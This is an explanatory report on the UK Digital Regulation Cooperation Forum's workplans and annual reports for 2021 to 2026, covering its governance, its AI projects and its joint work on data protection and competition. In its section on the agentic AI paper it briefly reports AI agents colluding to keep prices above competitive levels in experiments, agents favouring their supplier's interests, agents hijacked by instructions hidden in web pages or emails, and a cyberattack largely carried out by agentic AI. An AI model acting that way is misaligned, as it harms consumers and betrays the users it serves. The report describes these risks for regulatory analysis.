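# The annual workplans and reports of the UK Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, 2021 to 2026

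## What the forum is and how its yearly cycle works

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is a voluntary group of four UK regulators that coordinate how they oversee digital services. Each spring since 2021 it has published a workplan listing the joint projects its members plan for the coming financial year. Since 2022 it has also published an annual report on the year just ended.

The regulators need to coordinate because one online service can fall under several bodies of law at once. Rijo (2026), in *DRCF*, an explainer for the trade site PPC Land, gives the example of a news site with a consent banner. The data protection regulator oversees the banner. The competition regulator also has an interest if a dominant platform designs its consent screens so that users share data with it and not with its rivals. The online safety regulator deals with scam adverts on the page, and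 the financial regulator deals with adverts for unregulated investments.

### Four members and no powers

The four member regulators have these remits:

- The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law. Since January 2025 it has also run a special regime for the most powerful digital firms.
- The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law and the rules on cookies and tracking.
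- Ofcom regulates broadcasting, telecoms and, under the Online Safety Act 2023, search engines and services where users share content.
- The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial services, including the payments, loans and investments that firms sell online.

The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom launched the DRCF on 1 July 2020. The FCA first took part as an observer, then became a full member on 1 April 2021. On 30 September 2026, the ICO became the Information Commission, a board-led body with the same functions, but DRCF publications still use the old name.

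The DRCF makes no rules and takes no enforcement decisions. It says, in a passage Rijo quotes, that it "does not provide formal advice or direction to member regulators". When the members agree on a position, each still makes its own decision and answers for it. Stephen Almond, a director at the ICO, said in evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Digital regulation* (2021): "There is no process whereby we can overrule one regulator within the grouping." If two members disagree, one has to persuade the other.

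The forum's four member regulators fund it in equal shares. The Institute for Government, a think tank, put the core team at around 20 full-time staff in May 2026. Some are on secondment from the regulators and others have contracts through Ofcom. Kate Jones is chief executive. The chair rotates among the heads of the four regulators. Nikhil Rathi of the FCA handed the role to Sarah Cardell of the CMA in April 2025, and the Institute for Government still listed her as chair in May 2026.

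### From call for input to annual report

The cycle for 2025/26 began in October 2024 with a call for input, a public request for views on what the DRCF should work on. The DRCF's *2025/26 Workplan* (2025) reports 47 responses, of which 51% came from industry (about 24 responses), 41% from civil society and academia, 6% from other regulators and 2% from government (one response). Some people gave their views at roundtables instead.

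The forum added this step later. The DRCF's *work plans* page first mentions a call for input in connection with the third workplan, for 2023/24. A year earlier, the forum relied on direct talks with outside groups, a parliamentary inquiry and the replies to a government consultation.

The members' chief executives then agreed the workplan, and the DRCF published it on 30 April 2025, noting where it had adopted a suggestion. Several respondents had asked about agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks for a user with little supervision. The DRCF made it one of three topics for that year's horizon scanning, its study of emerging technologies, and promised a publication in 2026. It carried the suggestions it did not adopt forward to its planning for 2026/27.

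The DRCF's notes on which ideas came from respondents are useful but imprecise. It attributes ideas to "several" or "various" respondents, so readers cannot tell how many supported a topic, or whether the regulators would have chosen it anyway.

Some DRCF projects involve all four members, such as the study of agentic AI, while others involve two, as when the ICO joined the FCA's AI Lab. The annual report includes both kinds, so an achievement it lists may be the work of only two regulators.

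The DRCF published its report on 2025/26 on 27 April 2026, the same day as its next workplan, as has become usual. The summary on the DRCF's *Annual Reports* page lists the paper *The Future of Agentic AI* among the year's outputs, so the forum kept that promise. A drawback of this timetable is that people who answer the autumn call for input have to comment on next year's priorities about six months before they can read the report on the current year.

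| Financial year | Workplan | Annual report |
|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 10 March 2021 | 28 April 2022 |
| 2022/23 | 28 April 2022 | 28 April 2023 |
| 2023/24 | 28 April 2023 | 17 April 2024 |
| 2024/25 | 17 April 2024 | April 2025 |
| 2025/26 | 30 April 2025 | 27 April 2026 |
| 2026/27 | 27 April 2026 | due spring 2027 |

The DRCF's website gives later dates for some of these documents. It dates the second workplan 16 March 2023, although the plan appeared on the government's website in April 2022. It dates one annual report 7 July 2025, although the date on the report's cover is April 2025.

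### Three ways of ordering the programme

The DRCF has sorted its projects under three successive sets of headings. The first workplan, *Plan of work for 2021 to 2022* (2021), had three priority areas, which were responding strategically to developments in industry and technology, developing joined-up approaches where regulations overlap, and building skills and capabilities. The first area contained four joint projects, on the design of online services, algorithmic processing (the DRCF's early term for automated data processing and decisions, including AI), advertising technology and end-to-end encryption. The regulators meant to form single teams for these projects as far as possible, so that companies would deal with them once rather than three or four times.

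The headings for 2022/23 and 2023/24 were coherence, collaboration and capability. The DRCF's *Plan of work for 2022 to 2023* (2022) defines coherence as resolving tensions where the members' legal regimes overlap, collaboration as working jointly on a problem that all of them face, and capability as acquiring the skills and staff to do so.

The forum changed its headings much more than its projects. In 2021 it had grouped advertising technology, encryption, algorithms and horizon scanning together. With the new headings, it placed advertising technology and encryption under coherence, algorithms under collaboration, and horizon scanning under capability.

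In April 2024 the DRCF adopted a vision for 2024 to 2027 with five parts, which the FCA lists in this order:

1. protecting and empowering people online
2. unlocking digital innovation and economic growth
3. supporting regulator effectiveness
4. leading domestic and international discussions
5. anticipating future developments

The earlier headings described how regulators work with each other. The first two parts of the vision are about results for the public and the economy, which are more ambitious and harder to check. The DRCF groups projects by their "primary driving force" but accepts that many serve several parts of the vision.

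The 2025/26 workplan puts innovation and growth before protection, reversing the order in the forum's vision. Horizon scanning has its own part in the vision, but the workplan lists it under growth, along with the joint work on data protection and competition. Following individual projects from year to year is therefore more reliable than comparing sections, because a section may have grown only by taking in work from elsewhere.

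### From preventing harm to promoting growth

The forum's stated purpose has also changed. The 2021 workplan opens with the benefits of digital technologies but within a few lines turns to worries about "the possibility of new types of harms". The regulators wrote that governments were calling for strong, independent regulation to make life online safer and fairer.

A year later Gill Whitehead, the first chief executive, said she looked forward to a digital economy that was "pro-growth and innovation friendly" and also protected people from growing online harms. The figures in that year's plan were still all about harm. For example, 76% of people aged 13 and over had had at least one harmful experience online in the previous four weeks, and enquiries about possible scams had risen by a third in a year.

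Cardell's foreword to the 2025/26 workplan begins with what AI, quantum computing and data sharing could do for the economy, and does not use the word "harm". She called the UK's appeal as a place to innovate "the theme of my tenure as chair" and wrote that the DRCF would help the government deliver its policy objectives.

This partly reflects one chair's emphasis. Rathi, writing in the same month as the outgoing chair, gave more space to reducing risks and protecting vulnerable people. But the government had been pressing in this direction for years. After publishing its Plan for Digital Regulation in July 2021, it wrote to the DRCF with its priorities and, Financial Institutions News reported, sought a "pro-innovation" approach. By spring 2025, each of the four regulators had separately set out what it was doing to support growth.

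Promoting innovation was one of the DRCF's six original objectives, and its recent plans still include work on protection. The 2025/26 plan covers fraud and online choice architecture, the way a service presents options, which can steer or mislead users. In its summary of the 2026/27 plan, the DRCF (2026) promised a "pro-innovation and pro-consumer approach", with new research into consumers' attitudes to AI risks. The shift towards innovation is clearer in the regulators' stated reasons for cooperating than in their list of projects.

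### What the annual reports count

Whitehead wrote in 2022 that success would mean the joint work had made each regulator more effective in its digital responsibilities. That is a sensible test, but the headline figures in the annual reports do not measure whether this happened.

The highlights page of the DRCF's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025) mostly lists activity figures. One event drew over 400 people, another 200 and a third over 120, and the DRCF's LinkedIn posts had 3.1 million "impressions" (times shown on a screen). The DRCF also claims nine case studies from an advice service for businesses, but the text two pages later makes clear that seven had been published and two were still to come. When the DRCF (2026) reported on its AI forum of March 2026, it again led with the number of speakers and guests.

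Attendance shows that people find the DRCF worth their time, but it cannot show that two regulators gave a company the same answer, that complying with the rules became cheaper, or that fewer people were harmed.

One figure in the highlights does concern results. The DRCF estimated that its joint AI research alone "likely saved each regulator £200k", or £800,000 if that holds for all four. The highlights don't show how this was calculated. The year's AI research included surveys of 4,000 consumers and of 750 organisations that develop or use generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code). The estimate presumably compares each regulator's share of the cost with the cost of a separate study. If so, a regulator that would never have commissioned such a survey alone saved nothing, although it may have learned something. Even an accurate savings figure would not show whether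 any regulator acted differently because of the research.

The best result of coordination is often preventing a conflict, and nobody can directly count conflicts that never happen. The 2024/25 report also states that it does not capture the everyday contact between the regulators' staff. Still, the DRCF's members could publish some better measures. In the 2025/26 workplan, they undertook to "identify and resolve any points of conflict" in how their rules apply to AI, and they could report how many they found and how many they settled.

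Dropped projects are another useful measure, but they are hard to find in the record. In the foreword to the 2024/25 report, Jones wrote of "exceeding expectations in our Workplan". According to a footnote in the workplan published alongside it, one 2024/25 proposal, to update a 2021 joint statement on competition and data protection, did not go ahead because the timing of new data protection legislation had changed. That is a fair reason, but it belongs in the main account of the year.

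### The argument over a statutory board

The DRCF is a voluntary forum, and almost from the start people have disputed whether that is enough. In March 2019, before the DRCF existed, the Lords committee proposed a Digital Authority with power to instruct regulators. In December 2021, the committee called the DRCF "a small step in the right direction".

The committee's main worry was conflict between regulators' aims. Encryption is the standard example, since a privacy regulator may want more of it while a regulator charged with protecting children may want less. Elena Abrusci, an academic witness, told the committee that without an independent chair or a procedure for such trade-offs, power might be unbalanced among the forum's members. The committee also heard that a voluntary forum could dissolve at short notice. Andrew Murray, a law professor at the London School of Economics, objected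 that the DRCF was planning work on children's rights without a seat for the Children's Commissioner.

The committee did not want to merge the regulators, and warned against it. Its recommendations were these:

- Parliament should put the DRCF on a statutory footing as a "Digital Regulation Board", with power to resolve conflicts by directing its members.
- The members should have legal duties to consult and cooperate with each other, and be able to share powers and regulate jointly.
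- An independent, non-executive chair, accountable to Parliament, should lead the board alongside other independent members.
- Other statutory regulators with significant digital interests should become full members, and advisory bodies partial ones.
- A joint committee of both Houses should oversee digital regulation, including the new board.

In April 2021 the three founding members had themselves pointed to the possible limits of a voluntary approach and suggested legal duties to consult and cooperate, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. But they did not want an authority above them, and in evidence to the committee the DRCF argued that such a body would create more interfaces to manage and might duplicate scarce resources. Ofcom's Kate Davies added that taking in new members too quickly could weaken the forum's ability to get things done. In the introduction to its next workplan,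 in April 2022, the DRCF quoted the committee's praise and its call for more coordination but did not mention the proposed board.

The government replied in March 2022 and rejected the board. It argued that a body able to direct regulators might "confuse issues of regulator independence and accountability", and that ministers and Parliament should settle trade-offs between regulators' remits. It also rejected the joint committee, saying it risked duplicating the work of existing committees. The joint committee examining the draft Online Safety Bill sided with the Lords committee on this point, while the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee preferred the existing arrangements.

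The government's argument is strong against the power to direct, because how much privacy to give up for child safety is a political question, and an appointed chair would be an odd person to decide it. The argument is much weaker against the accountability proposals, because an independent chair who reported to Parliament and had no power over anyone would not have threatened the regulators' independence. The regulators also have to make trade-offs whether or not a board exists. They now settle many of these in private, and, as the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee pointed out, Parliament may want to hold someone responsible for how they do it.

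The government chose to put duties in separate laws instead of setting up a board. By July 2022, according to the House of Lords Library, it planned to require the ICO to consult other relevant regulators, place a similar duty on the CMA's digital markets unit, and include provisions in the Online Safety Bill to help Ofcom and the ICO work together on privacy. This was much closer to what the regulators had asked for than to what the committee had recommended. The DRCF still has the same four members, one of which still provides its chair. It still has no statutory remit and answers to Parliament only through its individual members.

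## How AI's place in the programme grew

AI has been in the DRCF's programme since the first workplan, which covered it under "algorithmic processing", one of four joint topics. The name of the work changed almost every year. By the sixth workplan, in April 2026, the forum had made AI a priority. MLex's *Fast-moving AI set as priority for UK cross-agency regulatory oversight* (2026) quotes the forum's promise of "cross-cutting insights" to inform its approach.

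| Year | Name of the work | Place in the programme | Promised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | Algorithmic processing | One of four joint topics | Events and a report on auditing algorithms | More than 20 events and two papers |
| 2022/23 | Algorithmic transparency | Collaboration | Support for better transparency | Research on outside auditors continued into 2023/24 |
| 2023/24 | Governance of algorithmic systems | Collaboration | Shared definitions of principles, study of generative AI, research on auditors | Fairness workshop, roundtable with 19 firms, interviews with auditors |
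| 2024/25 | AI assurance, AI adoption, responsible AI | Growth and protection | Findings on auditors by summer 2024 | Findings in July 2024, two surveys, transparency workshop |
| 2025/26 | AI | Growth, and parts of other projects | Resolve conflicts between rules on AI, publish on agentic AI | Agentic AI paper, second forum on responsible AI |
| 2026/27 | Consumer interest and AI, among others | Priority | Research on attitudes to AI risks, review of ways to manage them | Report due spring 2027 |

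### The algorithm papers of 2022

The DRCF's 2021 examples of algorithmic processing were systems that recommend and rank products, personalise prices and choose what people see online. These systems can save users time and reduce firms' costs. They can also narrow the range of products people see, encourage addictive behaviour or treat people unfairly in ways that are hard to detect.

The regulators planned to publish a report in "Q4" on the tools they needed to assess and audit algorithms. They also planned to make compliance easier for businesses, for example by simplifying impact assessments, in which firms study the risks of their own systems. The DRCF's *Annual report 2021 to 2022* (2022) lists two papers, both published on 28 April 2022. That was four weeks late if Q4 meant the last quarter of the financial year, and four months late if it meant the last quarter of the calendar year.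 The annual report mentions no progress on simplifying impact assessments.

The first paper covered the benefits and harms of algorithms, the interests the four regulators share, and the areas where common principles and tools would help. The second covered how algorithm auditing works in practice, the state of the audit market and what regulators might do. The DRCF concluded that the right audit depends on the possible harm, the business model, the people affected, how an organisation develops and uses the algorithm, and the relevant law. It proposed three types of audit: governance, empirical and technical.

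A hypothetical case shows how they differ. Suppose a regulator suspects that a video app's recommendation system steers teenagers towards extreme dieting videos.

- **A governance audit** checks whether the company followed the right procedures. The auditor reads the impact assessment, finds out whether it considered under-18s, and asks who approved the system and what happened to complaints. This needs little technical skill, but a company can have good paperwork and a harmful feed.
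- **An empirical audit** measures what the system does. The auditor opens test accounts with stated ages of 14 and 30, plays the same fitness clips on each, and counts the dieting videos among the next 100 recommendations. A count of 20 for the younger account and 5 for the older would support the suspicion. The auditor can do this without the company's help, but test accounts may not behave like real teenagers, and the counts do not explain the difference.
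- **A technical audit** examines the data, code and method. The auditor might find that the system ranks clips by expected viewing time, and that teenagers in the training data watched dieting videos for longest. Rerunning the system with a different goal would show whether the gap closes. This requires access to the company's systems and experts who are hard to hire.

A regulator trying to establish harm would probably start with the empirical audit. It would usually also need the technical audit to decide what the company should change.

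### From audit to assurance

The DRCF then turned from methods of auditing to the businesses that sell audits. In its *2023/24 Workplan* (2023), it promised research on third-party auditors and how they could help firms comply with the law. Over the following year it mapped the market and interviewed assessors about their capabilities and difficulties.

The DRCF published the findings on schedule in July 2024. By then it called the subject AI assurance, which covers services and methods that test whether an AI system is trustworthy and meets stated requirements. It held a webinar on standards and safety frameworks in December 2024 and published an article on what each regulator expected of assurance in January 2025. It also cited an estimate from the consultancy Frontier Economics that assurance already accounted for 5–10% of business spending on AI.

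The purpose of the work had changed along with its name. In 2021 the regulators wanted to equip themselves to audit algorithms, and raised the possibility of setting standards for audits. By 2024 they were asking how to support the growth of the assurance market. This makes practical sense, because four regulators cannot inspect every AI system in the economy. But an auditor has an incentive to please the company that pays it, so a larger private market makes common standards more important. Neither the 2023/24 nor the 2024/25 annual report lists a common standard or a joint audit by the regulators. For 2025/26 the DRCF planned to continue the auditing work mainly through an internal "Skill Share" group, which outsiders will find hard to follow.

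### Fairness, transparency and the government's principles

In March 2023, a month before the third workplan, the government published a White Paper on AI regulation. It set out five principles and asked each existing regulator to interpret and apply them in its own field. The DRCF's four regulators could interpret the same principle differently, which gave them a reason to coordinate. The DRCF undertook to build "common understanding and definitions" of the main principles, and named fairness as an example.

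Fairness means different things in the members' regimes. In data protection law it concerns how an organisation handles personal information. In consumer law it concerns, among other things, whether a contract term is unbalanced against the customer. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires financial firms to deliver good outcomes for customers. A lender's algorithm could therefore satisfy one regulator's test and fail another's.

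The DRCF's *2023/24 Annual Report* (2024) describes a workshop where the members compared these meanings and how they apply them online. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law, took part. A year later the members held a similar workshop on transparency, with the commission, the energy regulator Ofgem and the Bank of England.

The DRCF says the workshops allowed members to "identify areas of overlap in their understanding" of the principles. The annual report does not name these areas or give a shared definition of either principle, although it refers readers to an article on each. Identifying overlaps is useful preparation, but companies mainly need to know where the regulators differ and what to do about it.

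The White Paper shaped this work directly, and the government influenced the DRCF in other ways too. It asked for a "pro-innovation" approach and paid for the forum's AI and Digital Hub, an advice service for businesses. In January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which promoted AI adoption as a source of growth and urged regulators to improve their AI skills. Three months later the DRCF described its work on AI as "aligned to" that plan.

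Still, the algorithms project began two years before the White Paper, and respondents to the DRCF's calls for input ask for work on AI every year. The government seems to have influenced the aims of the AI work more than the decision to do it. It has also made the forum more important by not legislating. According to a spring 2026 commentary on Mondaq, a site that carries articles by professional firms, an AI bill was reportedly unlikely in the May King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative programme. The commentary attributed the DRCF's importance to the UK's unsettled approach.

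### Surveys on generative AI

The DRCF first named generative AI as a subject for study in its 2023/24 plan. In January 2024 it held a roundtable with 19 firms adopting the technology, then published or commissioned two larger pieces of research.

One gathered data from 4,000 consumers. It was probably part of research that, according to the DRCF, the FCA and the CMA commissioned from Thinks Insight & Strategy and published in July 2024. That project also looked at how people might use generative AI for financial or debt advice. The DRCF reported these results from the 4,000:

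- 92% had heard of generative AI.
- 75% had used it or seen it used in search.
- 70% wanted developers to do more to stop their tools creating harmful content.

The 75% figure includes people who had only come across generative AI while searching, so it is a poor measure of how many choose to use it. The 70% figure shows broad support for more safeguards, but it does not measure what people would give up to have them. The research also aimed to measure the harm that errors in these tools cause, but the annual report gives no figure for that harm.

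The other survey covered 750 public and private sector organisations. The DRCF wanted to know how they use AI and how regulation affects them. The annual report describes who took part but gives no results. It says the research could help regulators "identify and reduce regulatory barriers to AI adoption", which assumes that such barriers exist. The survey could have tested that assumption by showing how often regulation held organisations back compared with cost, lack of skills or doubts about AI.

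### The agentic AI paper

By April 2025 the DRCF was saying that AI "cuts across many of our activities", including horizon scanning, fraud and the regulators' own technology. Its AI project for 2025/26 had four parts: sharing knowledge about new applications, resolving conflicts between the members' rules, continuing the work on auditing, and holding a roundtable with financial firms.

The DRCF's promised paper on agentic AI, *The Future of Agentic AI*, is dated 31 March 2026. It draws on desk research, workshops with specialists from the four regulators and a public call for views in autumn 2025. The DRCF also ran a series for innovators on the same subject. The paper is meant to prompt debate, and the regulators state that it does not indicate their policy.

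The paper defines agentic AI as "systems of AI agents that behave and interact autonomously to achieve their objectives". An agent takes in data, makes decisions and carries out actions. A chatbot that finds a cheap flight is an assistant, while a system that plans the trip, books the flight and pays for it is an agent. An agent need not use a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, so the definition can include recommendation systems, which were among the DRCF's main examples in 2021.

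The DRCF described five levels of autonomy: tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. It classed most products in use as assistants or operators. An operator can submit an expense claim from start to finish once a user authorises it. The DRCF called the top two levels largely theoretical, which was a cautious judgement even in March 2026. The same paper described a cyberattack in which agentic AI carried out 80–90% of the work.

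To think about the future, the regulators adapted four scenarios from the ICO's *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI*. These combine two uncertainties, how capable agents become and how widely people adopt them:

| | Low adoption | High adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capability** | Scarce simple agents | Just good enough to be everywhere |
| **High capability** | Agents in waiting | Ubiquitous agents |

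The second scenario in the top row is useful to regulators because it separates how widely agents are used from how well they work. Many people could come to rely on agents that still make frequent mistakes. But the paper mentions the scenarios mainly in an annex and organises its analysis by subject, so readers cannot easily tell which problems belong to which scenario.

The analysis covers four areas:

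- **Governance.** A company remains responsible for complying with the law when it uses an agent. When several companies' agents interact, however, it may be hard to find out which one caused an error. The paper recommends logs of what agents do and clear points at which they must ask for human approval, such as before making a payment. Some industry respondents said they could not monitor every step and preferred oversight of results.
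- **Data protection and cybersecurity.** Agents often work better with more data, but the law allows them only the personal data they need for the task. Wide access also makes them attractive to attackers, who can hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads.
- **Consumer rights.** An agent may favour the interests of the company that supplies it, perhaps because of an undisclosed commercial deal. Retailers may also design their websites to influence agents. Agents could make online services easier for some people to use and leave others behind.
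- **Competition.** A few firms that already hold large amounts of personal data could dominate the market. Agents that set prices might also collude. In several experiments, agents based on language models kept prices above the competitive level without instructions to do so, although researchers have seen this only in controlled or simulated settings.

The paper's main example is a shop's customer assistant that recommends products, offers discounts and arranges refunds. The ICO would be interested in its automated decisions about customers, the FCA in any offers of credit or insurance, and the CMA in refunds, contract terms and possible collusion. The DRCF says Ofcom's remit could apply if the assistant takes information from other retailers' sites, but it also specifies that the assistant does not compare products across those sites, so the example is stronger evidence of overlap between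 three regulators than between four.

At their workshop, the specialists also looked for points of "regulatory friction" between the members' rules. The published paper explains how each regime might apply to agents but gives no example of one regulator's rules conflicting with another's. Perhaps the specialists found no conflicts, or settled those they found.

### Consumers and AI risk

The DRCF paired its planned research on consumers' attitudes to AI risks with a review of the regulatory measures for managing them. It opened the project on 30 June 2026 with a call for input on generative and agentic AI. A&O Shearman's *UK DRCF call for input on consumer interest and AI* (2026) describes two phases. The first covered the risks consumers feel exposed to and how much risk they would accept in return for the benefits of AI. The second covered the tools that regulators, policymakers, industry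 and consumers have for keeping risk at a tolerable level "without undue restriction on AI opportunities and growth".

Regulation Tomorrow's *DRCF publishes call for input in relation to consumer interest and AI* (2026) gives deadlines of 3 July for the first phase and 2 September for the second. Three days is enough time to submit existing research but not to do new research. Calls for input also tend to attract organisations more than individual consumers, so the DRCF will need surveys or interviews to answer its first question.

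The question treats risk as something people accept in exchange for a benefit, but someone deceived by a scammer's AI-generated voice may never have chosen to use AI. People can also accept a risk only because they underestimate it. Research on what consumers will tolerate would be more useful alongside the figures on actual harm that the DRCF set out to collect in its earlier survey.

### How much of the growth is real

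Some of the growth comes from new labels. Recommendation systems were called "algorithmic processing" in 2021 and can count as agents in 2026, and auditing came to be called assurance. AI work also already extended beyond its own project in 2021, when the plan included AI under skills through a working group with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

Judging by its publications, the DRCF's work on AI grew, but by less than a simple count suggests. The DRCF published two papers on algorithms from its first year's work. For 2023/24, it listed three publications on algorithms and AI governance, two of them blog posts. For 2024/25, seven of the 15 key publications in its report were mainly about AI, and an eighth was about synthetic media, which AI can generate. But at least three of the seven reported work from the year before: the roundtable with 19 firms,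 the consumer research and the study of auditors.

Staff and spending would be a better measure of AI's place in the programme. The 2023/24 report lists 15 projects and 208 regulator staff who took part in DRCF activities, and the 2024/25 report gives a core team of 16. Neither report breaks its figures down by topic. AI work has clearly widened from auditing algorithms to surveys, assurance and agents, but these reports do not show how much more of the regulators' time or money it takes.

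## Where data protection, competition and online safety rules meet

Several of the DRCF's longest-running projects involve two regulators whose laws apply to the same conduct. The laws usually agree. Sometimes, though, a change that one regulator would welcome causes a problem for the other, and the two have to work out what a company should do. Their main joint outputs differ a good deal in how much they settled:

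| Output | Regulators | What it settled |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, May 2021 | CMA and ICO | Rejected one reading of data protection law, left other questions to individual cases |
| Google's commitments on cookies, February 2022 | CMA, advised by ICO | Bound Google until it dropped its plan |
| Paper on harmful design, August 2023 | CMA and ICO | Shared expectations where the two laws mostly agree |
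| Joint statement, May 2024 | ICO and Ofcom | How the two would work together |
| Article on fraud, November 2024 | FCA and Ofcom | How the two would work together |
| Article on foundation models, March 2025 | CMA and ICO | No preference between open and closed models |
| Joint statement on age checks, March 2026 | ICO and Ofcom | Ticking a box is not enough, and services may collect the data they need |

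### How removing cookies could harm competition

The best-documented conflict concerns cookies. A cookie is a small piece of information that a website stores in a visitor's browser and reads on the next visit. A third-party cookie comes from a domain other than the one the person is visiting, such as the domain of a company with an advert on the page. A company with adverts on thousands of sites can use its cookies to recognise the same person on all of them.

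In January 2020 Google announced that it would phase out third-party cookies in its Chrome browser within two years. It planned to replace them with the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools for targeting and measuring adverts with less tracking. The privacy case for this was strong. According to the CMA and ICO's *Competition and data protection in digital markets* (2021), the ICO had found in 2019 that firms trading adverts in automated auctions held extremely detailed profiles of people and shared them repeatedly, often without their knowledge.

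Removing third-party cookies could harm competition by giving advertisers a reason to move their spending from publishers to Google. Suppose a bicycle maker can buy space from a newspaper or from Google. With third-party cookies, the newspaper's advertising partner can tell that a reader was looking at bicycles on another site yesterday. Without them, it may know only what the reader does on the newspaper's own site, while Google still knows what the same person has searched for and watched on its services.

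The CMA analysed a trial by Google and found that publishers lost around 70% of their revenue in the short run when they could not use third-party cookies to personalise adverts but their competitors could. The loss might be smaller if every publisher lost third-party cookies at once, but they would still be competing with Google, which would be using its own data.

The CMA (2025) later said it had feared that Google might keep the ability to track people while taking it away from rivals, use Chrome to favour its own advertising services, and deny Chrome's users substantial choice over how Google used their data. The last concern is about privacy as much as competition.

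### The joint statement of May 2021

The CMA opened an investigation in January 2021, and four months later it and the ICO published their joint statement, arguing that their aims mostly support each other. For example, if a social network has no serious rival, its users have to accept whatever terms it sets for personalised advertising, so more competition could also give them more privacy.

The CMA and ICO acknowledged two possible tensions. One arises when the CMA wants to increase competition by making a dominant firm share data with smaller rivals, because more companies then handle people's personal data. The regulators proposed limiting the sharing to what is necessary and proportionate, and building data protection into its design.

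The other tension comes from how large firms interpret the law. A platform might claim that data protection law lets it pass personal data freely among its own businesses but stops it sharing the same data with independent companies. Firms would then have an incentive to buy each other to combine their data. The regulators rejected this reading, saying that neither body of law allows such a "rule of thumb" and that transfers inside a corporate group must meet the same data protection principles as transfers outside it.

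This was the most useful part of the statement because it took an excuse away from large platforms. The regulators promised to assess everything else carefully, "case-by-case", but did not say what they would do if every remedy reduced either privacy or competition. In November 2021 the ICO went further in a formal opinion on online advertising, which the DRCF said reinforced the view that the two objectives are not "tradeable". Google's cookies were a difficult case for that view.

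### What happened to the Privacy Sandbox

Google offered the CMA a set of commitments. The CMA consulted on them in June 2021, obtained a stronger version that November and accepted it on 11 February 2022. It closed the investigation without deciding whether Google had broken the law. The commitments were legally binding, and under them Google had to:

- tell other companies about its plans and test results, and consult them
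- design the tools with regard to their effects on privacy, competition, publishers, advertisers and users
- observe a standstill period before removing cookies, so that the CMA could act if its concerns remained
- avoid favouring its own advertising business, and limit that business's use of data once the cookies had gone

According to the CMA and ICO's *The intersection between competition and data privacy* (2024), a note to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the commitments gave the ICO an explicit role in advising the CMA on whether the tools complied with data protection law. This went beyond a promise to consult, because the commitments included both regulators' concerns and the CMA could enforce them.

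Monitoring lasted more than three years. Google reported every quarter, and ING Bank, as monitoring trustee, checked how Google used data and whether it discriminated against rivals, with technical help from the consultancy S-RM. The CMA's public case page, *Investigation into Google’s ‘Privacy Sandbox’ browser changes*, says in its late 2024 entry that the trustee had reported no breaches of the provisions it monitored. The CMA also told advertising companies how to test the tools so that it could compare their results. The tests suggested that publishers would earn materially less if they used the unchanged tools instead of cookies.

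Meanwhile Google kept changing its plans. By May 2024 it intended to remove the cookies in early 2025. In July 2024 it decided to keep them and ask each Chrome user whether to restrict them. The CMA said its competition concerns remained and discussed changes to the commitments. In April 2025 Google also dropped the plan to ask users, and in May it asked the CMA to release it from the commitments.

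All 15 respondents to the CMA's consultation opposed the release. Some feared that Google would revive its plan or restrict tracking by other means. The CMA replied that its concerns had depended on the removal of cookies, and that it had no evidence that Google was planning what these respondents described. It released Google on 17 October 2025. Google announced the same day that it was retiring several of the main Privacy Sandbox tools.

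So the competition problem ended because Google dropped the proposed privacy improvement. While the plan lasted, the CMA and ICO stopped Google from redesigning online advertising on its own terms, which was worth doing. But they never had to approve a final design, and the case did not produce a tested way to end this kind of tracking without strengthening Google. If Google tried again, the CMA would need to open a new case or use its newer powers over digital markets.

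### The update that did not appear

The CMA and ICO said in 2021 that their views would evolve. In the DRCF's *Workplan 2024/25* (2024), they promised to update their joint statement to reflect changes in technology, policy and law. The new version was to cover access to data, data sharing, interoperability (the ability of different services to work together) and user choice.

The DRCF dropped this proposal because the timetable for data protection legislation changed. It had expected a bill to pass in 2024, but the government introduced another that October, and Parliament passed it as the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

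That removed the stated reason for waiting, but the CMA and ICO do not appear to have published an update since. In the 2025/26 workplan they committed only to exploring how to give "further clarity" on online advertising, and the DRCF's summary of its 2026/27 workplan does not mention the statement. The CMA and ICO restated their 2021 positions for the OECD in 2024, adding that privacy-enhancing technologies might help when a regulator orders a firm to share data. Companies that want the full joint position still have to rely on a document that predates the digital markets regime and uses the Privacy Sandbox as a leading example.

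### Open and closed foundation models

The same workplan promised a joint statement on foundation models, the large AI models on which developers build many products. This statement did appear, on 25 March 2025, as the article *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models* (Almond and Hayter, 2025). Almond wrote for the ICO and Hayter for the CMA.

Developers of open models let anyone inspect, change and use some or all of the main parts, such as the code, data or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Developers of closed models control who has access, often by charging customers to send requests through an online interface. Many models fall somewhere between the two.

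Releasing models openly helps competition, because small firms can adapt a model they could not afford to build. But it makes data protection harder, because the developer can no longer control how people use a model trained on personal data. Some businesses believed that the CMA or the ICO favoured one type of release. Almond and Hayter replied that neither regulator did, and that existing law could support both types.

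Their advice to developers depends on the type of release:

- Developers of open models could use licences or terms of use to require others to handle personal data lawfully. To rely on these, they must show that the safeguards work in practice.
- Developers of closed models may be able to rely more on technical controls, such as monitoring requests for misuse. They should also give business customers the right information about the model, its training data and its risks.

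Almond and Hayter also warned that the regulators would be concerned if a company interpreted data protection law too strictly in order to keep data from competitors. Their warning applies the 2021 position to AI.

The article settled whether the regulators had a preference, but it gave no test for the harder question of what makes a licence effective once thousands of strangers have copied a model. An open-model developer therefore knows that it may release a model, but not how much it must do afterwards to comply with the law.

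### Children's safety and age checks

Cooperation between the ICO and Ofcom began with two sets of rules that applied to the same companies. The ICO's Children's Code, which sets 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use, came into force in September 2020 and gave companies a year to adapt. At about the same time, Ofcom began regulating video-sharing platforms based in the UK. In 2021/22 the two regulators held workshops for industry on how the regimes differed, worked together on their guidance and commissioned joint research into what children and parents thought of age checks.

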